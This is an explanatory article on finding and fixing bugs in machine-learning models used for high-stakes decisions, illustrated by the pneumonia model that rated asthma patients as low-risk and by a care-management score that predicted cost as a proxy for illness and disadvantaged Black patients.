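# Finding and Fixing Bugs in Machine-Learning Models That Make High-Stakes Decisions

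## What a bug, an edge case and a fix are in a learned model

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients are in danger, and driverless cars use them to recognise what is on the road. Like all software, they fail, and some of the failures do serious harm. Debugging means detecting a fault, locating its source and removing it. The methods for debugging ordinary programs are well established, but those for learned models are much less so, and engineers disagree even about whether "bug" is the right word.

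### From examples to behaviour

Take a model that sorts newly admitted patients into low and high risk. Its makers start from past records. Each record holds some facts about a patient, the features (age, blood pressure, earlier illnesses), and an outcome, the label. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the predictions. A training program compares each prediction with the recorded outcome, computes a penalty for the gap and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, over and over. The quantity it lowers is the objective, usually an average over the n training records:

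L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f_w(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_w(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here f_w is the model with weights w, x is a patient's features, y is the recorded outcome and ℓ is the penalty. The formula has no term for danger or medical knowledge, so training can use any pattern that lowers the average penalty, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a reason. Because the objective is an average, a kind of patient who appears once in a thousand records has about a thousandth of the influence on it. Training can therefore leave the model badly wrong about such patients while barely raising the average.

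A programmer looking for the faulty line of code in such a model often finds none. The code that trains and runs the model may be correct, and the wrong behaviour comes from the weights. A large network has hundreds of millions of weights or more, and changing one can alter the output for many unrelated inputs. Nguyen, Tian and colleagues (2025) judge in *A Systematic Survey on Debugging Techniques for Machine Learning Systems* that the programmer's usual tools, such as breakpoints that pause a program for inspection, are often inadequate here. Sometimes the code is at fault, for instance when a script scales the input data wrongly. The survey divides development into nine stages, from choosing a model through collecting, cleaning and labelling data to monitoring after release, and a fault that enters at any stage can spread to later ones.

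### When an error is a bug

In ordinary software, a bug is behavior that violates the specification, a statement of what the system must do that is precise enough to check. Kästner (2025), in the engineering textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, gives the example of a function that returns the date after a given date. The specification determines the right answer for every input, so a single wrong date is a bug, even if the developers decide that fixing it is not worth the money. Engineers use machine learning for questions like "does this scan show cancer?" because nobody can write such a specification for them. They accept from the start that some answers will be wrong, and a model that is right in 90 percent of test cases may be a good one. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug" and asks instead whether a model fits its purpose.

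Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at Google DeepMind keep the word "bug" in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019), defining it as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. They write specifications for the parts of a task where they can. One specification is that an imperceptible change to a picture should not change its label. They show a network that labels a photograph as a sloth with more than 99% confidence and, after such a change, as a race car with the same confidence. We can call this a bug without fully specifying what a sloth looks like.

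Kästner's advice suits an isolated mistake, but it works less well for an error that recurs across one kind of case and hurts people each time. For such errors, it is more useful to define a bug more widely, as behaviour of a deployed model or system that its makers or the people affected have good reason to call wrong, whether or not a written rule forbids it. Sometimes a rule covers only the system as a whole. Waymo's robotaxis broke such a rule when they passed stopped school buses, but no rule specifies what the networks inside the car should compute.

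A single wrong output rarely shows whether the error is an expected miss or part of a systematic problem. Engineers can find out by measuring the error rate on a slice, a subset of cases that share a feature. If doctors report that a model has missed a certain cancer in young children, Kästner's method is to gather the matching test cases and check whether the reports are part of a larger pattern. An error rate close to the model's usual one suggests an expected miss, while a much higher rate suggests a systematic problem. Very small slices give unreliable rates, so engineers may have to collect more cases before they can tell.

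That difficulty is worst for edge cases, which are kinds of situations that are rare in the data or in use. An edge case is critical only when an error in it does serious harm. The unmodified objective treats critical and harmless edge cases the same.

### A good score and a bad slice

Engineers usually check a model with a held-out test, in which they keep back part of the data before training and score the finished model on it. This exposes a model that has only memorised its examples. But the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, so both contain any quirks of that source. A quirk can create a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. Kästner describes cancer models that learned to read the scanner's identification number in the image. Mobile scanners serve patients too ill to move, and cancer is more common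 among them, so the number helped predict cancer. A shortcut like this raises the score on a held-out test. Relying on it may be justified if the choice of scanner is also known when the model is used, and the model is not meant to replace the judgement behind that choice. But patterns in past records can also be dangerous to rely on, as with a pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk.

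The other weakness of the held-out test is that it can hide a high error rate in a small group. Suppose the patient-risk model makes a million decisions and 99% of them are right, which leaves 10,000 errors. Suppose also that 1,000 of the decisions concern patients transferred from another hospital, and that 30% of these, or 300, are wrong. The other 9,700 errors are spread over 999,000 decisions, a rate just under 1%, so a decision about a transferred patient is about thirty times as likely to be wrong as one about any other patient. Yet correcting all 300 errors would raise the overall accuracy only from 99% to 99.03%. A held-out test of 10,000 random cases would contain about ten transferred patients and three of these errors, while chance alone moves the overall score by about a tenth of a percentage point from one test to the next.

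*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that nobody had labelled. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to spot enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays, where its accuracy was 87%. When they divided the images by recorded facts such as sex, age and camera position, accuracy ranged from 80% to 94% across the groups. They then used a clustering algorithm to group the images by the model's predictions and by image features that a second network had extracted. Accuracy across these 15 groups ranged from 61% to 92%.

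In the worst group, the model classified nearly every heart as enlarged. Part of this poor result may come from the grouping method, since an algorithm that has access to the model's predictions can put its false alarms in the same group. In another group, largely men with a high body-mass index, accuracy was 89%, above the average, but the model detected only about one in ten of the enlarged hearts, against 47% overall. Few people in this group had the condition, so the model was almost always right when it almost always predicted no enlargement. Checking groups separately therefore does not help much if performance within them is measured the wrong way.

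### Five questions for a fix

Suppose now that the engineers hear about the transferred patients and release a corrected model. What the correction is worth depends on five questions.

1. **Is the reported case now right?** This is the easiest thing to check and the least informative, because a model can simply memorise the cases that people complained about.
2. **Are others of its kind right?** This is the generality of the fix. Measuring it takes fresh cases from the slice, ones that played no part in the repair.
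3. **Did anything else get worse?** A case that worked before a change and fails after it is a regression. A fix has locality to the extent that unrelated behaviour stays as it was.
4. **Have the engineers found the root cause and removed it, or only blocked its effect?** The root cause is the data, objective, component or interaction whose removal would have prevented the bug.
5. **Does the correction hold in use and through later releases?** The mix of patients changes, and the next version of the model may undo the repair.

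Regressions are easy to overlook because average accuracy can rise while they happen. If an update to the patient-risk model corrected 2,000 ordinary errors but got all 1,000 transferred patients wrong, overall accuracy would still rise to 99.13%. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured this effect in small language models with seven to nine billion weights. Between the Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 releases, the score on a hard multiple-choice test rose by 8.2 percentage points, but the new version missed 274 of the 999 questions that the old one had answered correctly. The old version had given many of the lost answers with low confidence, so some were probably lucky guesses. On school arithmetic, the same update lost only 45 of 1,075 correct answers.

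The definition of a root cause suggests testing a suspected cause by removing it, retraining the model and seeing whether the error goes away. Kästner recommends what-if tests of this kind, such as retraining a loan model without some unusual records to see whether a disputed decision changes. But many training methods involve chance, so the same data and settings produce a slightly different model each time. If a decision changes after one retraining, that is only weak evidence that the removed records caused it.

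Engineers can't run such a test if they don't know which model made the decision. They need an audit trail, which is a record of data, versions, inputs, outputs and changes that lets someone reconstruct a decision later. Kästner's minimal log has one line per prediction, with the date, the model, its version, the inputs and the output. If engineers also record the data and code behind each version, they can trace a patient's score back to the inputs, data and code that produced it.

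### Kinds of remedy

The bluntest fix is to restrict the model's use. The hospital stops scoring transferred patients and has a nurse assess them instead. This takes effect immediately and cannot change the model's other decisions, but transferred patients lose any benefit the model gave them, and staff must reliably identify them.

One fix is to leave the model running and add a rule that overrides some of its outputs. For example, the rule could prevent the system from ever rating a transferred patient as low-risk. The rule is ordinary code, so engineers can read it and test it against a specification. However, the fault remains in the model and can still cause errors in cases that the rule's author did not foresee.

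To fix the cause, engineers usually change the data or the objective and retrain the model. They can add records of transferred patients, correct bad labels, drop a misleading feature or raise the penalty for errors on that slice. According to Kästner, Apple's Overton system lets developers define slices such as "nutrition-related queries" and improve each one separately, typically by adding labelled examples. However, retraining may shift every weight in the model and change decisions that nobody meant to change.

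Editing weights is meant to make a smaller change. Nguyen and colleagues describe methods that trace a failure to particular neurons, the small computing units of a network, and then search for better values for their weights. They also describe ways to combine several trained models so that one can compensate for another's faults. A small edit to the weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, so engineers have to measure its locality as they would for any other fix.

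Rollback means putting an earlier version back into service. It helps only if the earlier version lacked the bug, and it discards every improvement made since. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), a set of university course slides, describes how to prepare for it. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version, and the system returns to the old one automatically if quality measures fall. In a shadow release, both versions run but the system uses only the old one's predictions, and engineers compare the two. If the quality measure is overall accuracy, a canary release will miss the errors on transferred patients for the reason already given. Sheng and Lu tried a partial rollback, sending the tenth of requests that looked most at risk of regression to the old model. When they chose those requests using signals that compare the two versions, accuracy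 changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 percentage points in three trials. Sending a request back also risked losing a correct answer from the new model.

### Ways of seeing why

Black-box testing evaluates a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. It can show that transferred patients get worse decisions without showing why. Interpretability is the degree to which people can tell from a model's workings why it gives an output.

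The most direct way to see how a model decides is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough to read. Kästner reproduces a scorecard for predicting whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. It has five lines, each worth between −1 and 2 points, and it predicts an arrest if the total exceeds 1. A judge can see that it uses age but not race. A wrong line in the scorecard is the closest thing a learned model has to a faulty line of code, and someone can simply remove it.

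When a model is opaque, engineers often use a separate method after training to explain its output. The result is called a post hoc explanation. They may train a simple model to imitate the opaque one and then inspect the simple model, or shuffle one feature's values among the patients and measure how much accuracy drops. These methods can expose a shortcut, but they can also mislead. As Kästner warns, the imitation may rely on a person's sex when the original never used it, and even a close match between the two models does not guarantee a correct explanation.

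Other researchers study a network's internals, a field called mechanistic interpretability. They switch off or alter components and measure how the output changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) both treat this as a third approach, separate from interpretable models and post hoc explanation, because it seeks the mechanism that the network actually uses. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) instead classes it as post hoc, because some of its tools work on an approximation of the network's activity and introduce their own errors. For someone tracing a bug, whether an intervention changes the faulty output matters more than this classification. The same survey says that such interventions give stronger evidence about a particular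 output, but that it is hard to combine many local findings into an account of how the whole model behaves.

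## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a project based in Pittsburgh tried to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. About 11% of the patients in their hospital records died, but many of the others could probably have recovered at home on antibiotics. Home treatment is cheaper than a hospital stay and, for low-risk patients, safer. The researchers wanted a model to estimate a patient's risk of death, so that doctors could send low-risk patients home and admit the rest.

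Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, used the records of 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, with 46 features for each patient. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured the error that mattered most for the decision, which was the share of patients predicted to survive who died. Among the 30% of patients the models rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died. The neural network was among the best, but all the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that a reliable comparison with logistic regression, a standard formula that weights each feature and adds up the results, would take about 450,000 patients on average.

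The network had a clearer lead on a second set of records. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reported each model's area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random patient who fared badly above a random patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The network scored 0.863 and logistic regression scored 0.774. However, logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients, so much of the gap probably came from a flaw in how the researchers built the model that scored 0.774. A set of readable rules scored 0.851, and chance could explain the difference between that score and the network's.

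### The rule about asthma

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that produced such rules. It searched the training records for if-then rules, such as one that rated patients under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood as low-risk. When rules conflicted for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the prediction with the higher total. The finished models averaged about 200 rules, and a doctor could read each one separately.

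One night the program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, tells the story as a member of the team that trained the neural network. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia patients. At the next project meeting, though, the team's doctors thought that the pattern was probably real, and explained how it could have arisen:

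1. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early.
2. Doctors see the asthma, treat the patient as high-risk and admit them at once, sometimes directly to intensive care.
3. This fast, aggressive treatment works so well that fewer of these patients die than of pneumonia patients in general.
4. The record then shows asthma and survival, but none of the 46 features shows how quickly or intensively the hospital treated the patient.
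5. Training finds that asthma goes with survival and lowers the predicted risk.

This explanation is plausible, but it was the doctors' judgement and nobody tested it. The direct test would be to treat some asthma patients at home and see how many died, but Cooper and colleagues ruled out randomising patients between home and hospital as unethical.

### Why the test data could not reveal it

The records and the admission decision concern two different quantities:

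- the records show P(death | features, the care such patients usually receive);
- the decision needs P(death | features, treatment at home).

For most low-risk patients, the probability of death may be similar in hospital and at home. Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed in 1997 that a hospital patient with a very low probability of death would also have a very low one at home. This assumption fails for asthma patients, because their low death rate depends on hospital treatment that they might lose if the model rated them low-risk.

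The held-out test could not reveal the problem, because the researchers had split a single database of hospital patients at random. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die under the usual care and that 15% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% looks perfectly calibrated on the test patients, while a prediction of 15%, the number the doctor needs, appears three times too high. Measuring errors on asthma patients alone does not help, because their recorded outcomes match the faulty model's predictions. The team also tested the network on ten more random splits, but the patients in every split came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care.

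Changing the objective could not have solved the problem either. Ambrosino and colleagues raised the penalty for giving a low-risk rating to a patient who then died. When they weighted this error 30 times as heavily as the opposite one, the rules rated 1,521 test patients low-risk and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%. But that penalty applies only to patients who died in hospital, and most of the asthma patients had survived.

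Data on people treated at home help only in part. The second set of records included such people, and the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients in that set. Only five of the 394 had a bad outcome, but 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how those patients would have fared at home. A trial can come closer to an answer by giving the model's advice to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Cooper and colleagues mention one such trial, with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which using a model that predicted deaths reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients.

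If a hospital had used the asthma rule to send patients home, more of them would probably have died, and the new records would eventually have contradicted the model. In other cases, new records can fail to reveal the harm even after patients have died. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves a therapy for patients whom a model expects to live longer. Patients with fast-growing tumours, who would have benefited, go without it and die sooner, as the model predicted. The model separates survivors from non-survivors well both before and after the centre adopts it.

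### Why the team gave up the network

The researchers had good reason to think that the network had learned the asthma pattern too, since it had trained on the same kind of records. They also knew of ways to repair it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) lists three: retrain without the asthma patients, delete the asthma feature, or change the recorded outcome of every asthma patient to death. The first leaves the model with no evidence about people with asthma, and the second leaves it unable to identify them. The third adds false deaths to the data to offset the effect of intensive care.

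But the team worried most about patterns that nobody had noticed. The rule learner had exposed the asthma pattern, but the more accurate network might have learned others that the rules missed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and survive more often, and the network might then recommend sending them home. Correcting the asthma pattern would not fix that error. The team therefore went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but it could be fixed by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive. The choice reduced accuracy only slightly, because the models' error rates on the larger data set were so close.

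An engineer can now search an opaque model for such patterns with far less work. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on the records of a stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some of the flaws reversed an established risk factor, much like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which could only submit invented patients and read the predictions, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, 60% of the 1,089 problems it reported that could be checked failed a check against the audited model. Most of these failed reports described real but very small effects, and someone would still have to sort through them.

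A second experiment is closer to the pneumonia case, because the fault came from the training records. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained a small network on simulated patient records that omitted many deaths among older women who worked as farmers. With a calculator to run its queries, the same language model found the group in all six runs. The 1990s team had no such tool. An auditor that finds an odd pattern still has to judge whether it is dangerous, which requires medical knowledge from outside the model.

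### One graph for each feature

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger data set with a model that was meant to be both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. Their version also allows terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The outcome y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability p of death. The function g turns p into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). β₀ is the baseline, f_j is the curve for feature j, and f_ij is a surface for features i and j together, which a reader can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise surfaces.

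The training program builds the curves from many shallow decision trees. It fits the single features first, then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. It kept ten of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms, including the 46 single features. The researchers repeated the training on 100 resampled versions of the data, averaged the results, and used the spread between versions to compute error bars for each curve.

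The full model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.854 without pairs and 0.843 for logistic regression. Two opaque methods that combine many decision trees scored 0.846 and 0.849. The results table doesn't include a neural network, but the paper reports that the 1990s network scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on these data, which would make it roughly equal to the new model.

Reading a term means looking up the patient's value on its curve. The age curve adds about −0.25 for patients under 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. A fever above 41.5°C adds one point or more. The heart-rate curve revealed that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero.

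The asthma term was negative, meaning that the model, like the earlier rule, associated asthma with lower risk. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that early, aggressive care explained these patterns too, and proposed removing or editing both terms if further study confirmed it. This supports the decision to distrust the network, although nobody has shown that the network had learned these two patterns or that they would have harmed anyone.

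Larger models are harder to read. The model for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. It matched the best opaque method, but nobody can carefully check that many graphs, and the paper covers only the six most important terms for each of three patients. The method also needs features that mean something to a person, so it does not suit chest X-rays, where the inputs are pixels.

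### Editing one patient's score

Consider a 40-year-old with asthma and pneumonia. The baseline of −2.20 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and the age curve adds −0.25. The paper shows the asthma term only as a small graph, so the example assumes a value of −0.30, and also that the patient's remaining terms add up to −0.40. The total is

−2.20 − 0.25 − 0.40 − 0.30 = −3.15

and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns it into a probability of 4.1%. An expert can remove the asthma term by setting it to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Suppose the hospital admits anyone whose risk is above 5%.

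| Asthma term | Total score | Risk of death | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30, as learned | −3.15 | 4.1% | home |
| 0, removed | −2.85 | 5.5% | hospital |
| +0.30, redrawn | −2.55 | 7.2% | hospital |

The edit has nearly perfect locality, meaning that it barely changes the scores of patients without asthma. Their scores change slightly because training centres each term so that it averages zero over all patients. If one patient in ten has asthma and the asthma term gives that patient −0.30, it gives each of the other nine about +0.03, which they lose when the term is removed. Every asthma patient gets the same correction, including those the engineers have never seen.

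The new value for asthma is hard to choose. Setting it to zero would treat asthma as harmless, which the doctors did not believe, and the records can't supply the right positive number because they contain no asthma patients treated at home. The held-out test doesn't help either, because the unedited model would probably score better on it, since its predictions match what happened to asthma patients under the usual care. The 2015 paper does not test an edited model on patients, so the evidence for the repair is the doctors' reasoning.

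### What an edit can miss

Whether the asthma term is a bug depends on how the model is used. Caruana notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should keep the term, because it makes the forecast more accurate. The same term is dangerous in a model used to decide who gets that care. People can see the term in a readable model, but they still have to check whether it suits the decision they are using the model to make.

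Removing the asthma term may also leave part of the effect in place. One of the 46 features counts how many of ten diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Wheezing and chronic lung disease, which often accompany asthma, have their own features. If patients with these conditions also received faster care, the terms for those features can still lower an asthma patient's score once the asthma term is gone.

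Deleting the asthma feature before training would make this worse, because training could then shift more of the effect onto those related features. Caruana (2017), in the slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, therefore advises keeping a suspect feature during training and editing its term afterwards. He also warns that an effect can move between a feature's own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction, so an expert who flattens the curve has to check the pair terms too.

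### Editing tools since 2015

Later researchers made such edits easier to carry out and check. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that lets a doctor reshape a curve on the screen, for example to make the risk of death from pneumonia rise gradually between ages 81 and 87. The tool shows how the edit changes accuracy and which patients it affects. It also keeps a history in which the doctor can record reasons and undo changes. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an operation that makes a curve only rise or only fall, while changing it as little as possible. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (2024) tried to automate the reading of such curves by having the language model GPT-4 describe a pneumonia model one graph at a time and look for anomalies.

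Recent work applies this kind of editing outside medicine, mostly with explainable boosting machines, a widely used form of the 2015 model. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses one on satellite images to find overshooting tops, the domes that strong storms push up through the cloud layer. The paper edits the model to change which ranges of the features count as a detection. Logistic regression does not allow such a local change, because a single weight covers a feature's whole range.

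*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes a two-stage procedure for correcting models that predict sideways ground movement in earthquakes. It corrects the learned curves of a few features whose physical effect engineers understand, without retraining the rest. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (November 2026) cautions that expert knowledge will not necessarily justify what such a model has learned, however readable it is. Earthquake engineers can use physics to determine the shape of a corrected curve, but the pneumonia doctors knew only that asthma should raise the predicted risk and had no comparable source for how much.

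## A care-programme score that used cost as a measure of illness

The pneumonia models had a bug because the records they learned from reflected the care that patients had received. Unequal care also contributed to a bug in a score used to choose which patients get extra help, but in that case the developers had chosen the wrong quantity to predict.

Many US health systems run care-management programmes for patients with complex health problems. Nurses coordinate each patient's treatment, and clinics set aside extra primary-care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial risk scores to choose whom to enrol. By industry estimates, these scores are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used scores in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019).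 They did not name its maker, but the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, at a 2024 hearing published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026).

The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, assuming that these patients would benefit most. No database records future health need, so the makers trained the model to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the coming year, which insurance records do contain. The model's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race.

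Cost seemed a reasonable measure of illness, since sicker people generally need and receive more care. It was also the industry standard. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used models of this kind, it scored them on how well they predicted cost.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

Cost understates the needs of patients who receive less care than others who are equally ill. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a White patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. A model that predicts cost perfectly scores a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five at $8,000. If the programme takes everyone who scores at least $8,000, a Black patient with four conditions scores $6,400 and does not qualify. A more accurate model would not help, because this one already predicts cost perfectly.

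Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less when the specific illnesses also matched. Less of the money spent on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the study was insured, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The paper suggests other causes, including poor transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, doctors' biased perceptions, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system. In one trial it cites, Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

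### Comparing patients with equal scores

The audit used records from a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. With one score per patient per year, there were about 100,000 scores to check. The method had four steps:

1. Link each score to the patient's insurance claims and medical record for the year that the score was meant to forecast.
2. Group patients with equal scores, since the score gives the hospital no reason to treat them differently.
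3. Within each group, compare the health of Black and White patients, using measures other than the model's target.
4. Make the same comparison for cost, which was the target.

If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the score is unbiased with respect to Y when

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome.

The score failed this test for health. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and at that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Physical measurements also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Enrolment in the programme might have changed patients' health and distorted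 the comparison, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

Black and White patients with similar scores had roughly similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A held-out test of errors in predicted cost would therefore have shown little wrong, even with separate results for each race.

Checking each group's share of places would also have missed the bug. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so they seemed to be getting more than their share. But they were considerably sicker on average, and the score gave them too few places for their level of illness.

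To estimate how many places were affected, the researchers simulated a corrected list. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the two patients being compared were equally ill. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A corrected model might not reach that figure, because the simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which a model can only predict. The simulation also never gave a place to a sicker White patient below the threshold.

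Doctors had a chance to correct the score, but their review did little to remove the bias. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital gave the primary-care doctor more information and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the paper's test showed that chance could explain the difference. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from among those with similar scores would have produced 26.9%.

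### Changing the prediction target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their targets. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest. The middle columns show what percentage of each outcome's total among all test patients came from this group.

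| Prediction target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The total-cost model serves as a control because it has the same data, features and training method as the other two and differs only in its target. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, so the increase must come from the change of target.

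The new target made the model worse at finding expensive patients, but barely changed its ability to find avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%). That matters because care-management programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and can increase spending on primary care. No one can tell from the data which target is best. Avoidable cost suits a programme meant to save money, and chronic conditions suit one meant to treat the sickest patients. Neither target measures how much a patient would gain from enrolling.

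The researchers contacted the maker only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the audit on its own national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then retrained the model with the same patients, features and training process, but with a target that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758, which is strong evidence that the original target was the root cause. A target that includes health would be expected to reduce a gap in illness counts somewhat, so blood pressure or laboratory results would have been a more independent check.

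Leaving race out of the features did not prevent the bias. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report finding biased models throughout the health system while working with dozens of organisations. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes their advice to focus on the target, because a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever features it uses.

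*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) qualifies that advice. It returns to the same case, training simple and complex models to predict cost and testing how well they identify patients who will have at least three chronic diseases. Leaving out some features made the selection more accurate and more equitable. This can happen when a feature predicts cost because it reflects access to care but adds little information about illness. Removing such features is useful when cost is the only target available, but it does not fix the root cause.

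### Finding the cause from outside the model

To find this bug, the researchers needed only to compare the outcomes of patients with equal scores and to know that the model's target was cost. They did not need to study how the model combined its features. If they hadn't known the target, they would have found the disparity but could only have guessed at its cause.

A readable model might not have made the bug easier to find. Its terms would have shown serious diagnoses raising the prediction, as a doctor would expect, and there was no term for race to arouse suspicion. The asthma pattern was visible in a single rule, but here the whole formula could look sensible and still predict cost instead of illness.

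In his written testimony to the Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argues that buyers and regulators can evaluate models this way without "opening the black box". He wants developers to state exactly what a model predicts, because many sell predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". He also wants the predictions then tested on independent data, overall and for protected groups. In a news report republished by the AI Incident Database, the computer scientist Rayid Ghani argues that developers should routinely run such tests before they release a model that affects people's lives.

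Outsiders seldom have the data for this kind of audit, which requires each patient's score linked to that patient's race, costs, diagnoses and test results. Companies usually keep their models proprietary, and privacy rules restrict access to medical records. Obermeyer and colleagues got their data through the hospital and could not publish them, so they released their code with a synthetic data set. Obermeyer later co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that tests models on its own patient data free of charge, but only models that their developers submit.

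Researchers without such access can still test the mechanism on public data. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports that models trained on a nationally representative US survey to predict high spending show the same bias. The problem was therefore probably not limited to one hospital or product, although survey data cannot show how any particular commercial score behaves.

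Less data may be enough to compare possible targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a measure called AEquity on this cost problem, using a sample of 1,024 patients (about 3% of the available data) with equal numbers of each race. The paper reports that AEquity could identify the least biased of the three targets from that sample. The auditor still needs records of all three outcomes for the sampled patients.

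An audit by outcomes also depends on measuring the outcome well. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model trained to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimated the risk of having diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. In the hospital's own data, Black patients made fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.31 against 4.94) despite being sicker. The chronic-conditions target may therefore have kept some of the bias, and the gap of 4.8 to 3.8 may understate the real one.

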